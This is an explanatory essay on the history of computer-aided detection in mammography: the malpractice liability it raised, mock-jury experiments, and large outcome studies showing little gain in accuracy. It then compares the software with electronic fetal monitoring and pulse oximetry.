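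In *Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp.* (2004), the Ohio Court of Appeals upheld the verdict. Gray's lawyers argued that the CAD result was hearsay, a second-hand statement that courts usually exclude. The judges disagreed because a computer is not a person and Ulissey had described what he himself saw on the screen. Her lawyers also argued that nobody had shown CAD to be reliable, but they had not raised this at trial, so the court considered only whether admitting the evidence had been an obvious and serious error. It decided that Gray's case had been weak anyway, since both of her experts had seen her later films before they judged the one from 1998.

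The decision is sometimes overstated. Ridley's *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door to future rulings* summarises a journal article that presents the decision as a court accepting CAD as reliable supporting evidence. Ulissey and the defence lawyer wrote that article with one other person. The judges had expressly left open whether the testimony should have been excluded, and Ulissey had told the jury that the standard of care did not require CAD.

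He told the jury that when CAD leaves a calcium deposit unmarked, there is a greater than 99% chance that the film shows no malignant calcium. That number is less impressive than it sounds, because about 99.4% of American screening examinations show no cancer at all, and anyone could say nearly the same of a routine film without running the software. Gray's film was no longer routine by the time of the trial, since everyone in court knew that she had developed cancer.

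A CAD mark on the film could instead have helped the patient's side. R. James Brenner, a radiologist and lawyer who was the third author of that article, argued that such a mark should not settle the case. He told AuntMinnie that the legal question is whether a reasonable radiologist would have recalled the woman, and that CAD marks so many harmless spots that nobody could recall every woman with a mark. To support this, he and colleagues, some of them at the CAD maker R2 Technology, studied 172 cancers. Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care* reports that these cancers were so subtle on earlier mammograms that at most two of five radiologists would have recalled the woman. CAD marked 42% of them, including 29% of those that none of the five would have recalled. A radiologist could therefore dismiss a correct mark and still have acted as most competent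 colleagues would.

Leonard Berlin, who chaired the radiology department at a hospital near Chicago, doubted that jurors would see it that way. He expected them to assume that a radiologist had erred if CAD marked the place where a cancer later grew, so saved marks could hurt a radiologist's defense. An engineer at R2 believed the company's customers had already discarded more than 8 million CAD results. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified in malpractice cases, advised keeping them, because a missing record can look like concealment and a saved one might show that the software had missed the cancer too. Thomas Greeson, a healthcare lawyer, pointed out that CAD might produce a mark in only one of several runs on the same film, so a saved result could be a fluke that nobody could reproduce.

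Mezrich and Siegel (2013), in *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography*, reported that 79.5% of the radiologists surveyed considered CAD, together with their own reading, to be the standard of care. When screening, 91.1% always used it, but only 24.4% routinely archived its output, and 82.2% worried that archived marks could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability.

Only 45 people replied, through a link on the Society of Breast Imaging's website or in a circular to subscribers of a trade publication. Radiologists with strong feelings about CAD and the law were probably more likely to reply. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error on the 79.5% would have been about 12 percentage points either way. The survey also took place after CAD had spread to most clinics, so it cannot show whether radiologists adopted the software because they thought they were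 legally expected to use it, or came to think so because it was already common.

### What mock jurors do

Experiments with invented cases give better evidence of how a tool's output affects blame, although they involve newer AI and mostly other kinds of scan. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two cases in which a radiologist had missed something serious, a brain bleed in one and a chest abnormality in the other. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in what AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. The table shows the brain bleed results from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

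| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | About 56% |
| AI also found nothing | About 50% |
| AI also found nothing, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | About 73% |

Contradicting a correct AI flag hurt the radiologist much more than agreeing with the AI helped. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% of participants in the chest case sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Telling participants the AI's error rate reduced the blame in this case too. This partly helps a sceptical radiologist, since a defence lawyer can explain false alarms to a jury, and CAD produced a great many of them.

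Perceived liability also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the same research group gave 282 people the brain-bleed case again, always with a correct AI flag that the radiologist rejected. When he had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when he had read it first without AI and then again with the flag. Radiologists who followed the FDA's rule of reading first and checking CAD's marks afterwards therefore had the better defence. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists still have reason not to disagree with AI, and patients then bear the anxiety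 and discomfort of extra tests.

Tobia and colleagues studied treatment instead of diagnosis. In March 2020 they recruited 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

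Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77 on average, and those who rejected it scored 3.87. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who accepted the advice scored 5.09 and those who rejected it scored 4.55. Doctors who rejected the AI's advice so they could give standard care were therefore not protected by doing so.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants, starting in 2023. The pattern held among 1,202 Americans, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. The gap was 0.72 among 248 German doctors, who stood in for the medical experts that German courts appoint. AI advice therefore seems to affect doctors' sense of what is reasonable much as it affects the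 public's.

Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses from both sides, as Tobia and colleagues point out. A bigger limitation for the history of CAD is that both chemotherapy studies assume the hospital already uses AI. Bernstein's team included a group who read nothing about AI, but didn't tell that group that most other radiologists used it. None of these experiments tests Kolb's prediction about a radiologist who refuses a tool that her colleagues have adopted.

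### One radiologist's choice

Using CAD could make sense for a radiologist even if it did nothing for her patients. Suppose she misses the same cancers with CAD as without it, and the same number of women sue. The software can then affect the court cases only by influencing the jury.

Brenner's study suggests that CAD would have marked about 42% of the subtle cancers she missed. If jurors react as they did in the brain-bleed case, she loses 73% of the time when there was a correct mark and 50% of the time when there was none:

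(0.42 × 73%) + (0.58 × 50%) = about 60%

Without CAD her chance of losing is 56% if nobody mentions the software, so the first radiologists to adopt it would be slightly worse off in court. But a patient's lawyer has more reason to mention it as more of her colleagues use it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of losing without CAD rises steadily from 56% when no colleague uses it to 80% when three-quarters do. It then passes 60% when one colleague in eight uses CAD:

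(60 − 56) ÷ (80 − 56) × 75% = 12.5%

Above that level, refusing to use CAD carries more legal risk than using it. CAD's share of older women's screening mammograms passed 12.5% between 2001 and 2003, while Medicare's new fee was encouraging clinics to adopt it. On these numbers, the fee could have started the spread and custom could have continued it. But the threshold depends heavily on how jurors judge the radiologist. If they give her credit for reading the film on her own first, the 73% falls to 53% and her chance of losing with CAD is about 51%. She would then be legally safer using the software even if nobody else had it.

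The financial value of this protection depends on how often women sue, which radiologists badly overestimated. In surveys described in Radiology Today's *Breast Imaging Lawsuit Risk Overestimated by Doctors*, radiologists put their chance of being sued in the next five years at 41% in 2002 and 35% in 2006. In those same surveys, 8% and 10% reported a malpractice claim in the preceding five years. For 2006, that works out to an estimated risk of about 7% a year and an actual risk of about 2%.

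A speaker at a 2001 radiology meeting put the average judgment in breast cancer cases at $300,000, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Suppose that three-quarters of colleagues use CAD, so that using it lowers her chance of losing from 80% to 60%. The yearly value of that protection is the chance of a claim times the loss times the 20-point difference:

actual risk: 2% × $300,000 × 20% = $1,200

feared risk: 7% × $300,000 × 20% = $4,200

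Suppose a radiologist shares a $100,000 computer-aided detection (CAD) machine with one partner for five years, so that each pays $10,000 a year. She reads 2,800 screening mammograms a year, and only Medicare, which covers a third of the women, pays for CAD. If Medicare pays $20 per examination, she takes in about $18,700 a year, which covers her share even without counting any legal benefit. At $7, she takes in about $6,500 and is $3,500 short. The legal risk she fears is large enough to justify covering that shortfall, though the actual risk is not.

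These sums leave out maintenance and reading time, and they count the whole judgment as her loss, although malpractice insurance normally pays most of it. She would still face the months of preparation, the distress and perhaps a higher premium. Her calculation also leaves out false alarms. If CAD raised her recall rate by three percentage points, as it did in the MammoReader study, she would call back 84 more women a year, and they and their insurers would bear the cost.

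### How much the fear of lawsuits mattered

The evidence that liability drove the uptake of CAD consists mainly of people saying it would or did. The speaker at the 2001 meeting, Carl Vyborny of the University of Chicago, said liability "could be a motivator" and acceptance might depend on whether CAD could keep radiologists from being sued. He made this prediction when R2 had installed only about 200 machines. Kolb and Anderson gave their opinions four years later, and Mezrich and Siegel published no result on why their respondents had started using the software.

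Court cases were too rare for radiologists to learn much from them. Freedman said in 2005 that CAD records had not decided any lawsuit over a missed breast cancer. *Gray* came closest to being an exception, but the radiologist in that case won without having used the software. Bettelheim reports that there are still few precedents for how newer AI tools change malpractice liability in radiology, and that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients.

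The timing is also evidence against fear of lawsuits as the main reason clinics adopted CAD. Failure to detect breast cancer was already a leading reason for malpractice suits when CAD went on sale in 1998, but hardly anyone bought it until Medicare began to pay for it. Fear more plausibly explains why clinics kept the software once it was common, since a radiologist who gave it up by then would have had to explain why. Because malpractice rules differ by state, researchers could check this by comparing how quickly clinics adopted CAD, and how long they kept it, in states where doctors face higher and lower risks of being sued. Neither the surveys nor the mock-jury experiments made that comparison.

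## What outcome studies found, and why early studies misled

Michael Ulissey, who testified for the defence in *Gray*, co-wrote a much-cited early study that favoured CAD. He and Timothy Freer used the software on routine mammograms and found a fifth more cancers with it than without it. Over the next 14 years, other researchers compared much larger groups of women screened with and without CAD and found little of that gain.

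### Reading the same films twice

In 2001 Freer and Ulissey published a study of 12,860 women. For each woman, a radiologist recorded a decision from the film alone, then looked at CAD's marks and decided again. They reported that the second look raised the number of cancers found by 19.5% and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. The share of cancers caught at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%. According to CancerNetwork, Freer told a radiology conference that no other new method had raised detection by 20% at once.

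Both decisions concerned the same women, so the comparison could not favor CAD merely because sicker women got it. The increase in false alarms was also modest. An extra 1.2% of the 12,860 women were recalled, which is about 154 recalls, or 19 for each extra cancer found.

But the study found only eight extra cancers. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists found 41 of the 49 without CAD, and with numbers that small the true gain could be anywhere from about 8% to 40%. The radiologists also knew they would look again, so they may have read less carefully the first time. Any cancer they would have noticed on a second look without CAD still counted as a success for CAD.

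Robyn Birdwell and colleagues at Stanford tested computer-aided detection (CAD) on 8,682 women and found 7.4% more cancers, according to Health Imaging. At the usual rate of four or five cancers per 1,000 women, that would be two or three more patients.

### Before and after clinics installed CAD

David Gur and colleagues (2004) used the records of an academic practice where 24 radiologists read 115,571 screening mammograms, about half of them before CAD was introduced. The radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 examinations without CAD and 3.55 with it, a gain of 1.7%. The margin of error ran from 11% fewer cancers to 19% more, so Gur's team could not rule out a benefit almost as large as Freer's. In their editorial on the result, *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, Elmore and Carney pointed to the difficulty of moving from the selected films used for FDA approval to screening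 in practice.

Joshua Fenton's group then collected 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Seven of the facilities began using CAD in that period, all with ImageChecker. Afterwards their radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by almost 20%.

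Sensitivity at the seven facilities rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened there with CAD had cancer, so chance could easily explain the difference. Fenton's team estimated that, if the gain was real, radiologists recalled about 157 women and sent 15 for biopsy for each additional cancer found. That is eight times as many recalls per additional cancer as in Freer and Ulissey's study.

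After CAD was introduced, radiologists also found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which is abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct, and fewer invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue. DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found.

In the accompanying editorial, Ferris Hall called the study the most comprehensive of its kind and its results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. He also objected that Fenton's team had not assessed how long radiologists need to get used to CAD. The team counted 124 months of CAD use across the seven sites, or about 18 months each, so the seven-month average reported by Imaging Technology News (2007) looks wrong. They also repeated the analysis without each facility's first three months with CAD, and the results barely changed.

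### One reader with CAD against two readers

Screening programmes in at least 12 European countries already used two readers, so British researchers instead tested whether CAD could replace the second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), by Fiona Gilbert and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women at three English centres. The trial used both methods on the same films for about 28 in every 30 women. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The reader with CAD recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4% for two readers.

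This trial is the best evidence that CAD helped anyone. Gilbert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader raised detection by 10%, so a single reader who matches two readers by using CAD is presumably finding about 10% more cancers than she would alone. But the trial had no group with one unaided reader, so it didn't measure that gain directly. American clinics mostly used one reader, so they needed a comparison between one reader with CAD and one without it.

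Matthew Gromet studied 231,221 mammograms at a practice in Charlotte, North Carolina. Imaging Technology News describes two groups, one with two readers and the other with one reader using CAD. Gromet found that a reader with CAD was more sensitive than a single reader without it and recalled fewer women than two readers did, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008).

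He took his figure for a single reader from the first of the two readers, which probably made CAD look better than it was. When the second reader caught a cancer that the first had missed, it was recorded as a miss for the first. The radiologists using CAD had no colleague checking their work, so similar misses could go unnoticed until the next screen. The comparison between CAD and two readers does not have this problem.

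### The larger American studies

In 2011 Fenton's group published results for more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted CAD. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* reports odds ratios, in which 1 means no difference, of 1.01 for finding a cancer and 0.87 for correctly clearing a healthy woman. If radiologists clear 90% of healthy women without CAD, a ratio of 0.87 means they clear about 88.7% with it, or 13 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Cancers found with CAD were no smaller and no earlier in stage than those found without it.

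Two years later the group published a result more favourable to CAD. *Short-term outcomes of screening mammography using computer-aided detection* (2013) used Medicare records of 163,099 women aged 67 to 89. Invasive cancer was equally common in women screened with and without CAD, but the odds that doctors found it at one of the two earlier stages were 27% higher with CAD. Women screened with CAD were also diagnosed with DCIS more often, and those without cancer had more follow-up tests and biopsies.

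A good screening tool should find cancers at an earlier stage, but the women screened with and without CAD may have differed in other ways. In Fenton's 2007 data, about three-quarters of the women at facilities using CAD had had a mammogram in the previous 9 to 20 months, compared with half of those at facilities that never adopted it. Frequent screening finds cancers earlier with or without CAD, and statistical adjustment may not remove the whole effect. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Mammo plus CAD increases cancer detection at cost of more false positives*, Fenton thought it was still unclear whether CAD did a typical Medicare patient more good than harm.

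Fenton's 2011 study used only film mammograms. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it. Lehman's team followed each woman for up to a year and adjusted for age, ethnicity, time since the last mammogram and other differences.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
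|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| All cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. For all cancers, the margin of error ran from about 16% fewer with CAD to 15% more, which includes a modest gain but not the 19.5% that Freer and Ulissey reported. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, which answers Hall's objection better than Fenton's team could.

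Lehman's team also looked separately at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD, usually because they read for several sites. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. In the press release, Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), Lehman called this "even more troubling" than the main result. She and her co-authors were more careful in the paper, where they wrote that this was a subgroup analysis and that readers should interpret it with caution.

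That caution is warranted because these radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall rate. A gap of six percentage points would therefore be about 15 cancers. Patients at the sites with CAD may also have had cancers that were harder to see.

### Why the gain shrank

Early tests used a far higher proportion of cancers than a radiologist sees at work. In the Italian test, 31 of the 120 cases were cancers that radiologists had not caught at screening. CAD marked 340 places across the 120 cases, according to *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, and it marked the right spot in 16 of the cancer cases. About one mark in 20 therefore pointed to a cancer, so a reader who checked every mark would soon find one. A needless recall in the test also didn't send any woman for a biopsy.

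Lehman's team estimated what radiologists using CAD would face in a clinic, assuming the most optimistic gain in cancers found, 20%. Radiologists find four or five cancers per 1,000 women without CAD, so the gain is about one more. CAD would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms. At three false marks per examination, the radiologist would have to recognise one correct mark among about 3,000 wrong ones.

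This makes small errors of judgment expensive. Suppose a radiologist correctly dismisses 99% of the false marks and acts on the remaining 1%, each in a different woman:

1,000 examinations × 3 false marks × 1% = 30 extra recalls

Thirty extra recalls per 1,000 is an increase of three percentage points, almost exactly what Fenton's team found when the seven facilities adopted CAD. The radiologists there could have correctly dismissed 99 of every 100 false marks and still produced that increase. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* also attributes CAD's disappointing results to false marks, though it reports only one or two per case.

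A radiologist can avoid those recalls by paying less attention to the marks. If she reads 2,800 screening mammograms a year, she sees about 8,400 false marks and, on the same optimistic assumption, perhaps three marks on cancers she would otherwise miss. She may not learn which three for a year or more. Ignoring nearly all the marks is a sensible response, but it also loses the benefit of the software. This fits Lehman's results, in which the recall and detection rates changed little with CAD. It also fits a 2014 reader study cited by Lehman's team, in which Cole and colleagues found that CAD's marks had no overall influence on radiologists reading digital mammograms.

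An experiment outside the clinic points partly the other way. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) told 28 radiologists how common cancer was in a group of women, how accurate an imaginary CAD system was, and whether it had called a mammogram positive. The radiologists then estimated the chance of cancer. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the system catches all of them but also flags 5% of the rest, a woman with a positive result has only about a 9% chance of having cancer. Across all versions of the task, the radiologists' estimates were too high by an average of 30 percentage points, and the base rate made no significant difference to their answers. Radiologists who reason this way might recall too many women, at least until they learn from experience. But the participants never saw a mammogram, and only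 three of them specialised in mammography, so the experiment is weak evidence of how experienced readers respond to false marks after seeing many of them.

### Trusting an unmarked film

A missing mark can also mislead a radiologist. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of one's own judgment. A radiologist with this bias might pass over a suspicious spot because CAD had not marked it, or search less carefully because CAD would also check the image. Lehman suggested automation bias as a possible reason the 107 radiologists did worse with the software.

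In Freer and Ulissey's study, CAD marked 40 of the 49 cancers, including eight that the radiologist had missed. The radiologist found the other nine, but a reader who relied on CAD might overlook them. If CAD typically added eight cancers, a reader would have to overlook eight of those nine to cancel the gain. But if the real gain is closer to 5%, or two cancers, overlooking two would cancel it.

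A 2006 reader study offers some direct evidence that readers do this. Taplin, Rutter and Lehman found that radiologists were less likely to call a visible, non-calcified abnormality suspicious when CAD had left it unmarked. Branch and colleagues found no such complacency. Radiologists in their study overestimated the chance of cancer even when a system that never missed a cancer had given an all-clear, which made the true chance zero. The FDA requires radiologists to read the film before seeing the marks. This should protect against dismissing a finding, but it doesn't prevent a hurried first reading.

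Automation bias is therefore a plausible explanation for the 107 radiologists' results, but nobody has shown that it caused them. None of the large studies recorded both where CAD placed its marks and which spots each radiologist had noticed before seeing them, so the data can't be used to distinguish radiologists who trusted CAD when it marked nothing from those who had harder cases.

### The case for CAD

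CAD had defenders throughout this period. Birdwell argued in 2009 that most of the evidence supported it. Stephen Feig wrote to the journals that had published Gur's and Fenton's papers. Edward Sickles, who in 1998 had doubted that his colleagues would pay for the software, co-signed the first letter. The ECRI Institute, which assesses medical technology, combined seven studies covering 392,015 women. Its analyst Meredith Noble told DOTmed that CAD caught some cancers that a single radiologist would have missed.

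In Gur's data, the seven busiest radiologists in his practice found slightly fewer cancers with CAD, while the group as a whole found slightly more, so the other 17 must have improved. CAD might help radiologists who read fewer mammograms, although differences within such small groups can easily be due to chance.

AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* reports that the medical physicist Robert Nishikawa observed that the largest studies tended to show the smallest gains. He thought this was related to their design, because studies that compare readings of the same films produce different results from studies that follow clinics over time.

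A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a clinic finds 40 cancers a year, and CAD allows it to find eight more that it would otherwise have found the following year. In the first year it finds 48. In the second year, eight of the usual 40 are already gone and CAD brings forward another eight, so the total is 40 again:

40 − 8 + 8 = 40

With CAD, eight women every year learn of their cancer a year sooner, but after the first year the clinic's detection rate is the same as it would be without CAD.

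The sensitivity figures have a related flaw. Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, imagines a centre that finds 800 cancers a year and misses 200 that doctors diagnose soon afterwards, for a sensitivity of 80%. CAD then finds 100 more, all of which the centre would otherwise have caught at a later screen:

900 ÷ (900 + 200) = 81.8%

The centre finds 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity rises by only 1.8 percentage points because the 100 additional cancers were also present before CAD, when nobody counted them as missed. Counting them would put the earlier sensitivity at 800 ÷ (800 + 300), or 72.7%, and the gain at nine points. Levman argues that this undercount substantially affects Fenton's 2007 and 2011 studies. It would also apply to Lehman's.

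The arithmetic in both arguments is correct, and it is a good reason not to read "no difference" as proof that CAD found nothing. The effects they describe can shrink a real gain to nearly zero but can't turn it into a loss, so they don't explain the lower sensitivity of the 107 radiologists. The arguments also don't show that a hidden gain exists.

If CAD led to earlier diagnosis, cancers should be smaller and at an earlier stage when found. Fenton's 2011 study found neither change. His 2013 study found a shift to earlier stages, but the doubts about frequent screening already mentioned apply to that result. Interval cancers should also become rarer. Lehman's team found 0.76 per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.62 without, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test, though, because CAD could not have prevented interval cancers that were not visible on the earlier mammogram,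 and the study's margin of error does not rule out a reduction of about 13%.

Other objections have weakened over time. Scanning film for CAD may have added errors, but Lehman's mammograms were digital. Companies kept updating their software, some products were probably better than others, and Lehman's newest data were six years old when she published. Still, clinics had bought the versions that she and Fenton studied, and Medicare had paid for them.

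The defenders also said that radiologists were using CAD badly. They may have been, and Lehman's team agreed that proper training might improve the results. But the benefit of a detection aid in practice depends on how people actually use it. In a clinic that bought CAD in 2005, the software was used by the clinic's own radiologists, with their existing habits and workload.

Gilbert's trial is the hardest result for CAD's critics to dismiss. It compared the two methods on mostly the same films, so neither the hidden cancers Levman described nor differences between clinics can explain the result. English readers recalled far fewer women than Americans did, which suggests they were better at dismissing false marks, or at least more willing to. CAD may well have been a reasonable substitute for a second reader in a programme like England's while adding little for a single reader in an American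 clinic.

### DCIS and deaths

The increase in DCIS is the most consistent change across the American studies. Calcium specks are often the only sign of DCIS on a mammogram, and CAD was good at marking them. Levman counts the extra cases as a success, because DCIS can develop into invasive cancer and doctors can treat it early. But some cases would never have caused symptoms, especially in older women who are likely to die of something else first. Doctors can't reliably tell which cases these are, so they treat most DCIS.

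According to The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis*, Fenton and colleagues attributed about one in nine DCIS diagnoses and one in 14 biopsies among Medicare patients in 2009 to CAD. They estimated that between 2001 and 2009, CAD led to DCIS treatment for 4,612 more Medicare patients and cost Medicare $279 million, including $163 million in fees and $115 million for the tests and treatment that followed.

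None of these studies measured deaths from breast cancer. Fenton's team calculated in 2007 that researchers would need about 750,000 mammograms just to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity reliably, and a study of deaths would have to be larger and last many years. The 2011 paper said only that CAD "may have little or no impact on breast cancer mortality." The evidence supports the conclusion that CAD, as American clinics used it, did not measurably improve the accuracy of screening, but not that it caused deaths. It also can't rule out that earlier treatment saved a few of the women with DCIS.

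## Other tools adopted before proof, and how they turned out

CAD's poor results could have been bad luck. Many tools go into use before anyone knows whether they help, and some do help. Three other medical tools make a useful comparison because they turned out differently: the electronic fetal monitor, the pulse oximeter and the deep-learning software that has succeeded CAD.

### Fetal heart monitoring in labour

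An electronic fetal monitor continuously records a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. If the pattern suggests that the baby is short of oxygen, doctors may deliver it quickly by caesarean, forceps or suction cup. In the older method, a midwife or nurse listens to the heartbeat, usually every 15 minutes in the first stage of labour and every 5 minutes in the second. Doctors hoped that a continuous record would reveal trouble sooner and so prevent deaths and cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement that can follow brain damage around birth.

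*The Ethics of Teaching Physicians Electronic Fetal Monitoring*, a strongly critical article, says that Yale physician Edward Hon introduced his electronic fetal monitor into practice in the late 1960s without a clinical trial, and that he and his colleagues did not disclose that they owned part of the company selling it. Randomised trials began in 1976. Doctors were monitoring 45% of American women in labour by 1980 and 85% later, according to The New Republic's *Most Common Childbirth Practice in U.S. Is Unnecessary & Dangerous*. Nearly half of the growth therefore came after the first trials.

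*Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017) combined 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. It is a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. Twelve of the trials compared continuous monitoring with listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals. In the table, a risk ratio of 1 means no difference, and the range in brackets is the margin of error. Because of rounding, the counts do not match the ratios exactly.

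| Outcome per 1,000 births | Listening at intervals | Continuous monitoring | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby died during or soon after labour | 3 | 3 | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.23) |
| Newborn had seizures | 3 | 1 to 2 | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) |
| Child had cerebral palsy | 3 | 4 | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) |
| Caesarean | 36 | 59 | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) |
| Forceps or suction delivery | 102 | 118 | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) |

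*Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* (Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors would have to monitor 667 women continuously to prevent one newborn seizure, and would perform 15 extra caesareans as a result. The fall in seizures is the best-supported benefit of monitoring. But cerebral palsy did not become rarer, and nobody knows whether the babies who avoided a seizure were healthier later in life.

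The trials do not rule out a small effect on deaths. At a rate of three deaths per 1,000 births, the margin of error runs from about 1.2 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 0.7 more. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the plan for a later trial, cites an analysis that counted only deaths from lack of oxygen during labour. That analysis found 58% lower odds of such deaths with continuous monitoring, but the margin of error was very wide, from 2% to 83%, and someone had to judge the cause of each death. Most of the trials took place before 1994, and only two were of high quality.

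*When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* (De Vries, Low and colleagues, 2025), a study of the monitor's use, reports one obstetrician's moral argument for it. She had watched a mother lose a baby whose heartbeat staff had checked only at intervals, and she thought a woman could recover from an unwanted caesarean but not from losing a baby. Her view is defensible given the uncertainty about deaths, but caesareans can cause infection, blood clots and, rarely, the mother's death, and the risks grow with each later pregnancy.

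The monitor has the same base rate problem as CAD. Worrying heart patterns are common and cerebral palsy is rare, so as many as 99.8% of babies with such patterns do not develop it, according to research that Alfirevic and colleagues cite. Doctors also read the same tracing differently, and sometimes disagree with their own earlier reading. Researchers tried to fix this with software that interprets the tracing, but De Vries and colleagues report no improvement for mothers or babies in a trial of 47,062 women.

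### Why hospitals kept the monitor

Lawsuits give obstetricians a strong reason to act on a worrying fetal heart tracing. A committee report published by National Academies Press cites a researcher's finding that 80% of obstetric malpractice claims in Massachusetts involved an alleged failure to perform a caesarean. The committee heard many anecdotes about doctors performing caesareans purely out of fear of lawsuits, but found no data on how many they perform for that reason.

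Three American professional associations now caution against routine continuous monitoring in low-risk labours, but this gives limited legal protection to a doctor who prefers to listen at intervals. In an earlier study of malpractice cases where evidence conflicted with common practice, De Vries and colleagues found that courts mostly sided with common practice, and that doctors who had followed their association's guidance often lost.

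Members of De Vries's team also spent 121 hours watching staff at a large American teaching hospital. Some obstetricians said that fear of lawsuits was not their main reason for monitoring, and that a tracing was poor protection because an expert witness could interpret it either way. Staff had more practical reasons to leave the monitor on. A nurse could watch several women from one screen and fill in records later from the tracing. Doctors who hardly knew the nurses on duty trusted a printed record more than a nurse's report. One medical student had spent five weeks on the unit without learning what listening at intervals was.

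One hospital got staff to listen to the baby's heartbeat at intervals, instead of monitoring it continuously, by changing its electronic records. The system had ordered continuous monitoring for every woman unless someone changed the order. A committee made listening the default and required a medical reason for continuous monitoring, after which staff used listening for more of the patients it suited. This suggests that convenience and habit had kept the monitor in use even among staff who knew the evidence, though one hospital can't show how much each influence matters nationally.

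### Pulse oximetry in anaesthesia

A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, usually at a fingertip, and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Patients under anaesthesia can run short of oxygen if a hose comes loose or the breathing tube is in the gullet instead of the windpipe. Without an oximeter, an anaesthetist has to notice a change in the patient's colour or wait for a blood test.

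Professional bodies, insurers and fear of lawsuits helped to make the oximeter standard. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of the doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts. In *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, Eichhorn (2020) describes leading a Harvard committee that wrote compulsory monitoring rules in 1985. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) used these rules as a model for its 1986 national standards, which encouraged the use of oximeters. It made oximeters compulsory in 1989. The ASA deliberately called its rules "standards of care", so an anaesthetist who ignored them and injured a patient could expect to lose in court. In 1990 its leaders told members that following the standards and using oximeters might save them a lot on insurance.

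In *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a chapter in a review of safety practices, Islam and Auerbach write that the case for the monitoring standards rested on "speculative evidence", but that few clinicians doubt the standards' merit.

The largest trial of oximetry, led by Jakob Møller, randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without an oximeter. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) review it with four smaller studies in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*. Staff detected low oxygen in 7.9% of the patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of those without, and they gave the oximeter group more oxygen. But 10% of the oximeter group had complications after surgery and 1.1% died, compared with 9.4% and 1.0% of the others.

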